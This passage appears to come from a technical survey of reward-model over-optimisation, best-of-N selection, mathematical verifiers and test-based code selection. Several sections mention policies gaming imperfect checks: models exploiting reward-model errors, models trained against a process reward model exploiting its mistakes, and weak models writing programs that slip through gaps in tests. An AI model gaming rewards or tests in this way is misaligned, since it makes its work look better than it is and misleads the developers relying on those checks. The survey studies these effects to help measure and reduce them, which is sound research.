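Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, d(α − β log d), and needed far more KL divergence for the same improvement or the same damage. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the two methods. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward during training. Liu and colleagues explain that this discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point. In the gold-model experiment, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early. It did not raise the gold score at any given divergence,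 although Gao and colleagues warn that other training settings might change this.

Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it in methods that train a language model directly on preference labels. The curve used to describe over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of gold scores. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem.

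### Larger reward models and more labels

With the language model and the number of labels fixed, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so the gold score reached a higher peak, at a greater divergence. The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because its ordinary responses were already better, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

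More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxy reward models of every size did barely better than chance. New labels helped more than repeated passes over the same ones. Guessing gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one with newer models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and tested best-of-N with up to 8,192 candidates. The highest gold score that each proxy reached grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is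 very slow, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%.

For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as its square root, but the square root fitted better for the larger proxies. The pattern also held with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the gold model's true ranking. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the KL divergence that a developer can usefully allow grows with log M. More labels therefore justify more candidates, though each further improvement takes many more of both. The experiment enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so it cannot separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts.

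### Ordinary noise and rare, large errors

Choosing answers by an imperfect score can still improve them. Suppose score and true quality are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5. A response that scores s standard deviations above average is then, on average, s/2 standard deviations above average in quality. The highest of 64 scores averages 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-64 gains about 1.17 standard deviations of quality, compared with 2.34 for a perfect score. With 1,000 candidates, the top score averages 3.24 and the quality 1.62. The average gain in score is always twice the gain in quality, but adding candidates never lowers average quality.

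Gao and colleagues prove a similar result for a proxy that equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. They call the shortfall regressional Goodhart. Since gold scores did fall in their experiment, the proxies must also have made errors of another kind.

Rare responses with hugely inflated scores are enough to cause a decline. If one response in 1,000 in the example above got an enormous score although its quality was 2 standard deviations below average, such a response would win whenever it was among the candidates.

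| Candidates | Chance that an inflated response wins | Average quality without inflated responses | Average quality with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 64 | 6% | 1.17 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.62 | −0.67 |

Quality peaks at around 60 candidates, and choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 is worse than picking a response at random. The reward model would still do well on an ordinary accuracy test, because only about 0.2% of random pairs contain a response with an inflated score, but a search through many candidates finds these responses.

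A reward model is most likely to make such errors on responses unlike any in its training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may learn that length is good without limit, and selection will then favour answers far longer than any that people compared. Gao and colleagues call this extremal Goodhart and think it explains most of the decline in their experiment, though they did not test this directly. They also warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately exploit a reward model, which theirs could not.

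### More cautious selection

The decline also appears when the true score is whether an answer is correct. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answer the grade-school problems in GSM8K and used an open reward model to choose among its answers. As the number of candidates grew, accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

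A developer could use a smaller N, but the best N varies with the reward model and the prompt, and finding it requires true scores that the developer usually lacks. Yu and colleagues instead lower the scores of unusual responses. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary responses, so its predictions are poor on unfamiliar ones. Their method, called caution, subtracts a multiple of this prediction error from the reward score and picks the response with the highest result.

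With caution, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 candidates. On BIG-Bench Hard it peaked at 18.5% and fell to 11.0%, which is a smaller drop than without caution but still a large one. Choosing by the penalty alone worked better on that benchmark, where accuracy peaked at 22.9% and ended at 22.1%. The penalty alone also beat combining it with the reward score on the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from choosing typical answers, and that the reward model's scores were a poor measure of correctness outside grade-school mathematics. The experiments used one small language model and mostly one reward model, so the penalty might help less with a better reward model.

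*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reward scores but uses them differently to choose an answer. Suppose repeated runs of best-of-N on one question return the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. A single run is usually wrong, but the most common answer over many runs is almost certainly right. Many fresh runs would take a lot of compute, so the method reuses one batch of N candidates. It draws thousands of small random subsets from the batch, with replacement, finds the highest-scoring candidate in each, and returns the most common final answer among these winners. This resampling, known as bootstrapping, needs no further text from the language model.

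The subsets have to be much smaller than the batch. If they were the same size, the top-scoring candidate would appear in about 63% of them and win every time it appeared, so the method would repeat best-of-N. With subsets of 8 from a batch of 64, each candidate appears in only about 12% of them, so a response with an inflated score cannot decide the outcome alone.

Rakhsha and colleagues tested the method on five benchmarks with three language models and two reward models. The method improved on best-of-N in 25 of the 30 combinations. However, it works only when candidates have short final answers to count, so it cannot choose among essays or summaries. It also fails when best-of-N tends to pick the same wrong answer, because that answer will win most of the subsets too.

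### Is best-of-N the best possible method?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked what any selection method can guarantee with an imperfect reward model. They compare the selected response with those of a better "target" model. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, best-of-N falls short of the target's average reward by at most about

C·log(1/ε)/N + ε√N

up to a constant factor and provided N is large enough. Here ε is the typical size of the reward model's errors on ordinary responses (the root of the average squared error). C measures how much likelier the target's responses are under the target than under the model that writes the candidates. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a response as good as the target's.

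The second term represents over-optimisation and grows with N. The winner's squared error is at most the sum of the squared errors on all N candidates. That sum averages Nε², so the typical error on the winner can be as large as ε√N. This worst case occurs when the errors are concentrated in rare responses, as in the example of inflated scores.

With the best choice of N, the guaranteed shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that on some problems best-of-N cannot do better. The best possible method achieves a shortfall proportional to ε. If ε is 0.01, the two shortfalls are about 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. Best-of-N matches the better rate under the stricter condition that no response is more than a fixed number of times likelier under the target than under the model that generates the candidates.

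Huang and colleagues also designed a method that achieves the better rate without the stricter condition. It sets a score threshold and accepts a response with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold, so it doesn't always return the top scorer. This caps how much selection can multiply any response's probability. With a cap of 100, a response that the model would produce one time in a million is returned at most one time in 10,000, however inflated its score. A setting separate from the number of candidates controls the cap, so adding candidates beyond a certain number cannot push performance below a guaranteed level. The ideal setting depends on C and ε, which a developer may not know. Yu and colleagues consider the method too conservative because it limits all unusual responses equally, including those that really are better.

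Sriraman and Block (2026) judge best-of-N more favourably in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. The two results do not contradict each other, because the papers start from different assumptions.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A high average true reward | A high win rate against ordinary responses from the same model |
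| Reward model's error | Average squared difference between its scores and the true rewards | How often it ranks a pair of ordinary responses differently from the true rewards |
| Gap between the model and the target | Average ratio of a response's probability under the target to its probability under the model | Share of the target's probability that exceeds a set multiple of the model's probability |
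| Best-of-N with the ideal N | Not optimal in general | Optimal |
| Best-of-N with N too large | Over-optimises | Over-optimises |

Sriraman and Block argue that their assumptions are closer to practice because developers train reward models on comparisons, and nobody observes a true numerical reward. Multiplying every score by ten would also not change best-of-N's choices but could greatly increase the squared error. They propose another variant of best-of-N that does not get worse as N grows, and prove that the method from the 2025 paper can do arbitrarily worse than theirs on win rate. They also note that in the 2025 paper's own experiments, well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the more complicated method or needed fewer samples. Huang and colleagues emphasise that their method sometimes did better when N had not been tuned.

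A win rate ignores how bad a losing answer is. Suppose a selector returns a slightly better answer than usual 95% of the time and a dangerous one 5% of the time. Its win rate could be high even though its average true reward is poor. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a low ranking error does not guarantee a high average reward. Their result therefore suits uses where people mainly care which of two answers is better, while the earlier analysis is more relevant where a rare bad answer would do serious harm. When answers are simply right or wrong, maximizing win rate is equivalent to maximizing average reward, and best-of-N is optimal as long as the developer chooses N well.

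## Trained verifiers for mathematics: whole answers and single steps

When a mathematics problem has one short final answer that the developer knows, a program can label thousands of solutions right or wrong by comparing their final lines with that answer, so nobody has to read them. A model trained on these labels, called a verifier, can then estimate whether a solution to a new problem is correct without an answer key. An outcome reward model is a verifier that gives a whole solution one score, while a process reward model scores each step.

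### Grading whole solutions

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) set the pattern for later work. It introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, with 1,000 kept for testing. OpenAI's GPT-3 models often failed on these problems because an early mistake usually made the later steps wrong. The researchers extrapolated that a model trained only on example solutions would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of the test problems, more than 50,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3.

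They therefore trained two models. The first, the generator, made two passes over the training problems and their example solutions, then wrote 100 solutions to each problem. With more passes, a single solution was more likely to be correct, but the chance that at least one of 100 was correct soon fell, because the model became overconfident and its solutions less varied. A program marked each solution as correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. The second model, the verifier, learned to predict these marks. It began as a copy of the generator, with a small added component that outputs the estimated probability that a solution is correct.

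The verifier made this prediction after every token, but only the last prediction was used as the solution's score. Predicting at every token was harder to learn than predicting only at the end, but it eventually worked better. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that this pushed the verifier to judge the reasoning throughout instead of memorising correct answers.

The researchers then used the verifier for best-of-100 on the test problems. With 6 billion parameters in each model, this did slightly better than a single answer from a fine-tuned model with 175 billion, so the verifier helped about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. The comparison somewhat favors the small model, because writing 100 solutions with 6 billion parameters takes over three times as much computation as writing one with 175 billion. The verifier helped only when it had many training problems.

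Accuracy rose as the number of candidates grew to 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that a larger search turns up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues later measured. Taking a vote among several top-ranked solutions improved accuracy. The best number to include was three to five with 100 candidates and about 30 with 3,200. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which suggests that the verifier relied on fairly crude cues.

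Some of the labels were misleading too. A solution with two mistakes that cancel out reaches the right answer, so the program marks it as correct. When the program marks a long solution as incorrect, the verifier has to infer which line was wrong.

### Labelling every step

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people check solutions line by line to find errors. A model based on GPT-4 wrote solutions to problems from the MATH dataset with one step per line, and labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps were valid but subtly misleading or unhelpful. The labellers could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, which might have biased them towards one method. To join the main stage of the project, they had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

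In that stage, labellers stopped at the first negative step. This took about as much work as grading whole solutions by hand, since a person without an answer key has to look for the first mistake anyway. It also made the comparison with outcome labels fairer, because both kinds of label indicate whether a solution contains an error, and step labels add only the location of the first one.

The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Solutions with obvious mistakes would have done little to improve the verifier, so the team mostly showed labellers solutions that the current verifier scored highly despite their wrong answers. They retrained the verifier between rounds of labelling. Only 14% of the labelled solutions were correct, though 73% of the steps were. In a later simulation, this way of choosing solutions made each label about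 2.6 times as useful.

With 1,860 candidates per problem, the process reward model chose a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the process model's lead over both widened with more candidates. On the easiest problems, adding candidates slightly lowered the outcome model's accuracy but not the process model's.

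The researchers also tested the methods on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates per question. The process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%. The outcome model scored lower than the vote on all three Advanced Placement exams, in calculus, chemistry and physics. Its overall score was higher only because it did much better on the AMC, a mathematics competition, with 49.1% against the vote's 32.8%.

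These results do not isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The outcome model was trained on about ten times as many solutions, drawn at random. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which their large process model supplied the labels instead of humans, much as the gold model did for Gao and colleagues. They trained small reward models on identical solutions with different kinds of label. The models trained with step labels selected more correct answers at every dataset size.

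Outcome labels from the large model also worked better than labels based only on the final answer, probably because the large model marked as wrong some solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. Step labels still did better than the large model's outcome labels, so this explains only part of their advantage.

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found little difference between outcome and step supervision on grade-school math problems. Lightman and colleagues think the amount of data explains this, because in their experiment a small amount of step labelling worked about as well as a large amount of outcome labelling.

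The process model still missed subtle errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. Whichever ball Alice moves, Bob's bag then has two balls of that colour among six, so the answer is 1/3. The generator's solution counted only one of the two and gave 1/6, and the process model accepted the faulty step.

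### From step scores to a solution score

Best-of-N needs one number per solution, so the system has to combine the step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them. Since labelling stopped at the first error, each score estimates the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier steps are. The product of these probabilities is the probability that the whole solution is correct, and this holds even if errors in different steps are related. A common alternative is to take the lowest step score, on the idea that a solution is only as good as its weakest step. The two rules can choose different solutions:

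| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Solution B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The product rule chooses B and the minimum rule chooses A. If the scores are accurate, B is the better choice, because A has three chances to go wrong. But when a solution is long, the product is sensitive to small errors in the scores. Twenty steps that each score 0.98 have a product of 0.67, which is lower than A's, although each of those steps scores higher than any step in A. If the verifier scores sound steps slightly too low, the product rule will unfairly favour short solutions.

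In Lightman and colleagues' tests, the choice between the product and minimum rules made little difference. The product rule scored 78.2% and the minimum rule 77.6%, a difference of three problems out of 500. When neutral steps counted as wrong, the minimum rule scored higher, 77.8% to 77.4%. Both rules remain in use. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), for example, uses the minimum.

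### Step labels without people

Few research groups can pay for 800,000 expert labels. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labellers with a language model and an answer key. To label a step, the model is given the solution up to that step and finishes it eight times. A program then compares the eight final answers with the key. The step's soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and its hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. If three of the eight succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

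Wang and colleagues used hard labels and applied the method to about 440,000 solutions. This takes a lot of computation, since a ten-step solution needs 80 continuations. With 256 candidates from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the resulting process model scored 44.5% on the same 500 MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an outcome model and 39.4% for a majority vote. A vote that weighted each solution by its process score reached 45.2%. The advantage was smaller on GSM8K, where the process model scored 93.2% and the outcome model 91.8%. The researchers suggest that step scores help less there because the solutions are shorter.

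### What completion labels get wrong

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, tried the completion method on a large scale and were disappointed. Their criticism in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) centres on the difference between a step's correctness and its chance of leading to the right answer.

The labels can be wrong in either direction. If a step is correct but the problem is so hard that the model finishes it successfully only 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance that all eight continuations fail, in which case the hard label marks the step as an error. If a step is wrong but the model still reaches the right answer 10% of the time, by luck or by repairing the mistake, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight continuations succeeds and the step is labeled correct.

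Zhang and colleagues trained process reward models on three kinds of label: those derived from completions, those from a 72-billion-parameter judge model that read each step, and the human labels in PRM800K. They tested each verifier by best-of-8 on seven benchmarks, and on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions whose first error the verifier locates and the share of correct solutions it passes, so it is low if either share is low.

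| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Human labels were by far the best for finding errors, even with less than a third of the data, and their advantage was largest on hard problems. The verifier trained on completion labels scored higher than the one trained on human labels on ProcessBench's grade-school problems, 74.0 to 68.2, but lower on its olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, 19.8 to 44.3. It passed only 54% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 86% for the verifier trained on human labels. This is consistent with completion labels having marked many correct steps on hard problems as errors. By contrast, a verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's published labels passed 95% of correct solutions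 on the same problems but located only 4% of the errors.

Best-of-8 ranked the three kinds of label in the opposite order, though they were only one point apart. None of the verifiers matched a majority vote, which scored 66.2%, while coverage was 74.7%. One reason is that best-of-N tests count only the final answer. A verifier is not penalized for accepting bad reasoning that ends in the right answer, and a stricter verifier may score lower for rejecting it. Zhang and colleagues also found that existing process models often gave their lowest score to the final step, where the answer appears. Under the minimum rule, such a model works much like an outcome model. Best-of-N results alone are therefore weak evidence of whether a verifier can find mistakes.

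To fix this, the team kept a solution for training only if the completion labels and the judge model agreed on where the first error was. This removed about 60% of the data. The verifier trained on what remained did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the completion labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge model's labels. After this filtering, hard labels also did much better than soft ones, a difference the noise had previously hidden.

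Completion labels are still in use. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) applies them to a model that writes software tests. People checked 450 step labels and corrected 46, or about 10%. Other researchers have looked for labels that need neither people nor an answer key. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a model checks each step several times and its combined verdicts become the labels, but mistakes it makes every time remain. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* uses symbolic arguments in which each step lists its supporting facts and the rule it applies. The label then depends only on whether the step is valid given what came before, not on whether the model can finish the problem.

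### Verifiers that write before they score

The verifiers described so far read a solution and output only numbers. A generative verifier first writes a critique, in which it can redo a calculation or test a claim. It then answers whether the solution is correct, and the score is the probability it gives to the word "Yes". *Generative Verifiers* (2024) introduced a version for mathematics and reports that it outperformed verifiers that only output scores. A generative verifier is a kind of judge model, but it produces a graded score that best-of-N can use. A developer can also sample several critiques and average their scores. If three critiques of one solution end with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the average is 0.6, and the disagreement is a sign that this score may be unreliable.

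Such a verifier can learn from critiques that another model wrote, even if some contain mistakes. It may also need fewer step labels. *ScalePRM* cites 2025 work by Khalifa and colleagues in which process models that reason at length matched or beat score-only models trained on far more labels.

In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that generative verifiers usually perform better than score-only ones but take more compute to run and are harder to train. They also find that models that solve problems better tend to be better at verifying solutions in writing, so this kind of verifier should improve as language models do.

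Comparing candidates in writing can be very slow. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, report that a language model took about 130 seconds to compare 16 candidates this way and choose one, while their own verifier took 0.006 seconds. Their verifier is a small network that takes the generator's internal activations as input and scores the candidates jointly, so it can take account of how far their answers agree. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model writing the solutions, they report up to 6% better best-of-64 accuracy than strong alternatives. Because the verifier is fast, it can also score answers while the candidates are still being written and stop the whole batch once one scores high enough. This reached the same accuracy as other verifiers in less than half the time.

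### Combining weak verifiers

If no single verifier is reliable, a system can combine several, as Saad-Falcon and colleagues' Weaver does with 33. Averaging their scores works poorly because the success rates of individual verifiers differed by as much as 37.5 percentage points. A weighted combination beat the plain average by up to 11.2 points when the weights were set using labels for all the data. Setting the weights from labels on only 1% of the data lowered accuracy by 20.1% on average.

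Weaver therefore relies mainly on how often the verifiers agree. Suppose half of all solutions are correct, and three verifiers with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60% make their mistakes independently. The first two agree on 74% of solutions, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. These agreement rates alone are enough to work out the accuracies.

For each pair, let m be twice the agreement rate minus 1, which gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. For each verifier, let e be twice its accuracy minus 1. If the mistakes are independent, m for a pair equals the product of the two verifiers' values of e. So for the first verifier:

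e² = (0.48 × 0.16) / 0.12 = 0.64

This gives e = 0.8, which is an accuracy of 90%. The equation also has the solution e = −0.8, an accuracy of 10%, so we have to assume that the verifiers are mostly better than chance.

The accuracies then determine how much each verdict counts. If the first verifier accepts a solution and the other two reject it, a simple vote would reject the solution, but the odds that it is correct are (0.9/0.1) × (0.2/0.8) × (0.4/0.6) = 1.5, or a probability of 60%.

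Weaver solves a fuller version of these equations. It allows for verifiers that are better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, and it estimates the overall share of correct solutions from a small labelled sample, often just five to ten questions. Before solving the equations, it turns every score into an accept or reject verdict and drops the least useful verifiers.

Weaver's weak point is its assumption that mistakes are independent. Reward models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, and Weaver would then count their agreement as evidence of accuracy. A 400-million-parameter model that imitates the combined scores kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for verification by up to 99.97%.

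### Using a verifier during generation

Even a perfect combination of verifiers fails if none of the candidates is correct. A system can instead use the verifier while the model is still generating solutions. In beam search, the system keeps only the highest-scoring partial solutions and extends those. But if the verifier scores one kind of step too highly, all the remaining solutions may share the same mistake.

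*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less strict kind of guidance. The language model suggests a next step, and the system gives it two scores. V is a process reward model's estimate of how likely the step is to be correct, and Q is a second model's estimate of how likely a solution continued from there is to reach the right answer. The system accepts the step with probability (V × Q)^α, where α sets how strongly the scores guide the choice. If it rejects the step, the model suggests another, up to five in total. If it rejects all five, it picks one of them at random, favouring those with higher scores. The system generates several complete solutions this way and takes a majority vote on their final answers.

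Q is needed because a step can be correct without being useful. A step that restates the problem might have V = 0.95 but Q = 0.2, so with α = 1 the system accepts it 19% of the time. A step that makes progress, with V = 0.9 and Q = 0.7, has a 63% chance. Raising α to 5 lowers these chances to about 0.02% and 10%, which makes the second step about 400 times as likely to be accepted as the first, up from about three times. To train Q, the researchers sampled ten continuations from each partial solution and recorded the share that succeeded. This share is Math-Shepherd's soft label, used here to estimate how likely a partial solution is to succeed rather than whether its steps are correct.

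If both scores were perfect and the model could suggest as many steps as necessary, the method with α = 1 would sample only the original model's correct solutions, in their original proportions. The limit of five suggestions per step makes this approximate. Fadeeva and colleagues describe rejection of all five as relatively infrequent, but it happened at about 46% of steps with α = 1. They report that the method had higher average accuracy than voting, weighted voting and beam search on five benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and logic. The models that wrote the solutions had between 1.5 and 4 billion parameters.

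### Where trained verifiers stand

The scores from 2021 and 2023 are now out of date. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments of early 2025, an open model with 7 billion parameters scored 96.7% on GSM8K and 87.1% on MATH with a majority vote over eight samples and no verifier. The GPT-4-based system of 2023 needed 1,860 samples and a process reward model to reach 78.2% on its 500 MATH problems. A verifier can add little on GSM8K, where coverage with eight samples was 98.1%, but it has more room to improve results on a set of olympiad problems, where the vote scored 44.4% and coverage was 59.6%.

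The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter process model, released in 2025, was still a standard choice in 2026. Fadeeva and colleagues used it as their main verifier, and Kim and colleagues compared their own verifier with it. Both groups worked with small generators, so their results do not show how much a separate verifier would add to the strongest current models. Those models also write long chains of reasoning in which they can make a mistake, notice it and correct it. A solution can therefore be right despite an earlier error, but the usual step labels and both rules for combining scores depend on the assumption that the first error makes the solution wrong.

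Liu and colleagues also found that a verifier's accuracy can drop sharply when the subject, the difficulty or even the format of the reasoning differs from what it trained on, especially if it only outputs scores. They report that process models are better than outcome models at ranking finished solutions but no better as a source of rewards in reinforcement learning. They think the likely reason is that process models have had too little training data, which makes their step scores noisy.

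*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes a more basic objection to training with process models. A process model is itself learned, so a model trained against it can learn to exploit its mistakes, and nobody can easily see why the process model gave a step a particular score. Neither problem arises in the same way when a program can check the work directly, although the program can test only what its programmers thought to specify.

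## Choosing code and proofs by running tests and proof checkers

A candidate can't pass a test suite or proof checker merely by resembling answers that people liked, because neither is trained on labelled examples. But tests examine only part of what a program does, and a proof checker verifies only the statement it was given, even if the user meant a different one.

### One bug report in CodeMonkeys

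*CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues that human reviewers had judged solvable. *Large Language Monkeys*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, used the benchmark's own tests to identify a correct fix. The CodeMonkeys system writes its own tests and uses the benchmark's tests only for final grading.

Suppose someone files an issue because a calendar program crashes when a user enters 29 February 2024. The system first finds the relevant code. A fairly cheap model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, reads every Python file outside the testing directories, about 2.9 million tokens per issue on average, and summarises the ones that seem relevant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then ranks these files, and the system puts the highest-ranked ones into the prompt, up to 128,000 tokens. The system does this once per issue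 and uses the result for all the candidates. For 92.6% of issues, the prompt contained every file that the official fix changed.

Claude next writes a test, a short script that should report failure while the bug exists and success once it is gone. The system runs the script on the unedited program and returns the output, and Claude either revises the script or approves it. Claude then writes an edit to the program. The system runs the script both before and after the edit, because a script that always reports failure would look correct on the broken program. Claude can rewrite the edit, rewrite the script or approve both. Each stage lasts at most eight rounds, and the system runs both stages ten times from scratch, producing ten edits and ten scripts.

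To choose among the edits, the system runs every script on every edit, 100 runs in all, and keeps the three edits that pass the most scripts. If edits tie for a place, the shorter one gets it. In the calendar example, the shortlist might look like this:

| Edit | What it does | Scripts passed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Applies the full leap-year rule | 9 |
| B | Treats every fourth year as a leap year | 9 |
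| C | Hides the error and stores an empty date | 7 |

The vote cannot separate A from B, because none of the scripts tried a year that the two edits handle differently. In the last stage, Claude sees the three edits, the files they change and one of the earlier scripts, and must write a new test to tell the edits apart. It might try 29 February 1900, a date that never existed. The system runs the new script on all three edited programs and on the original, and the output shows B accepts the invalid date. Claude can then choose A or write another test, for up to ten rounds.

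### What the selection gained

The ten edits included a correct one for 69.8% of issues, and the system submitted a correct one for 57.4%. Ehrlich and colleagues also ran the final selection on a pool of CodeMonkeys' own submission and those of the four systems then at the top of the benchmark's leaderboard. They skipped the vote because this pool had only five candidates per issue.

| | CodeMonkeys' ten edits | Five systems' submissions |
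|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.8% | 60.9% |
| Selected edit | 57.4% | 66.2% |
| At least one correct edit (coverage) | 69.8% | 80.8% |

The selector closed 48% of the gap between random choice and perfect choice for CodeMonkeys' own edits, but only 27% for the pool of edits from several systems. Its choices from the pool still did better than the best single system in it, which scored 62.8%. The selector may have closed less of the gap for the pool because each system had already submitted its preferred answer, so the wrong edits that remained were more convincing.

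Both the vote and the final run helped. Claude did worse than the vote when it read all ten edits and picked one, better than the vote when it chose from the shortlist of three, and better still when it could write and run new tests. The vote is weak because one model wrote all the scripts. If the issue is ambiguous, most of the scripts may contain the same misreading, and a correct edit will then lose the vote.

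The whole run cost $2,292, or about $4.60 per issue. Writing and revising the edits took 60% of the money and selection took 6%. After the first few rounds of revision, different mixes of extra rounds and extra candidates had similar coverage at the same total cost. Only extra candidates make selection harder, though, so the mix still affects the final score.

### Why more attempts cannot make up for weak tests

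A simpler system would sample programs until one passes the tests and return that one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this method has a ceiling when the tests accept some wrong programs. Let p be the chance that one sample is correct and passes, and f the chance that it is wrong and passes. The system ignores every sample that fails, so the program it finally returns is correct with probability

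p / (p + f)

This formula does not include the number of attempts. A larger budget makes it more likely that some program passes, but not that a passing program is right. If a model is right 5% of the time and the tests accept every correct program and 10% of wrong ones, then p is 0.05 and f is 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095. As the budget grows, accuracy rises toward 0.05/0.145, or about 34%, but does not exceed it.

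A stronger model has a higher accuracy ceiling with the same tests. If half its programs are right and 5% are wrong but pass (f = 0.05), the ceiling is 91%. One attempt by a strong model can therefore be more accurate than any number of attempts by a weak one. Stroebl and colleagues confirmed this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks. They sampled programs from many models, kept those that passed the original tests, and checked them against much larger test suites written later. The weaker the model, the more often its passing programs were wrong, and several models could not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o with any number of samples.

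The formula predicts much of the pattern. When fewer samples are correct, wrong ones make up a larger share of those that pass, even if no wrong program is unusually likely to pass. The researchers speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests, which may also be true.

The balance also gets worse from one attempt to the next, because the easy tasks drop out first. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a model of two kinds of task, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept all correct programs and a quarter of wrong ones. These values give the following results, as shares of all tasks:

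| Attempt | Returns a correct program | Returns a wrong program | Still has no passing program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 11.7% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 7.6% |

With unlimited attempts, the system returns a correct program for 72% of tasks and a wrong one for 28%. From the third attempt on, it is more likely to return a wrong program than a correct one. If a hidden bug does as much harm as a correct program does good, the system should stop after two attempts and report that it has no answer. If a bug does twice as much harm, it should stop after one attempt, and if a bug does ten times as much harm, it should not try at all. In the experiments, when a wrong program was assumed to do four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models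 shown. The share of wrong programs rose more slowly for some models, such as the Code Llama family, so they could usefully make many more attempts when a wrong program was assumed to do less harm.

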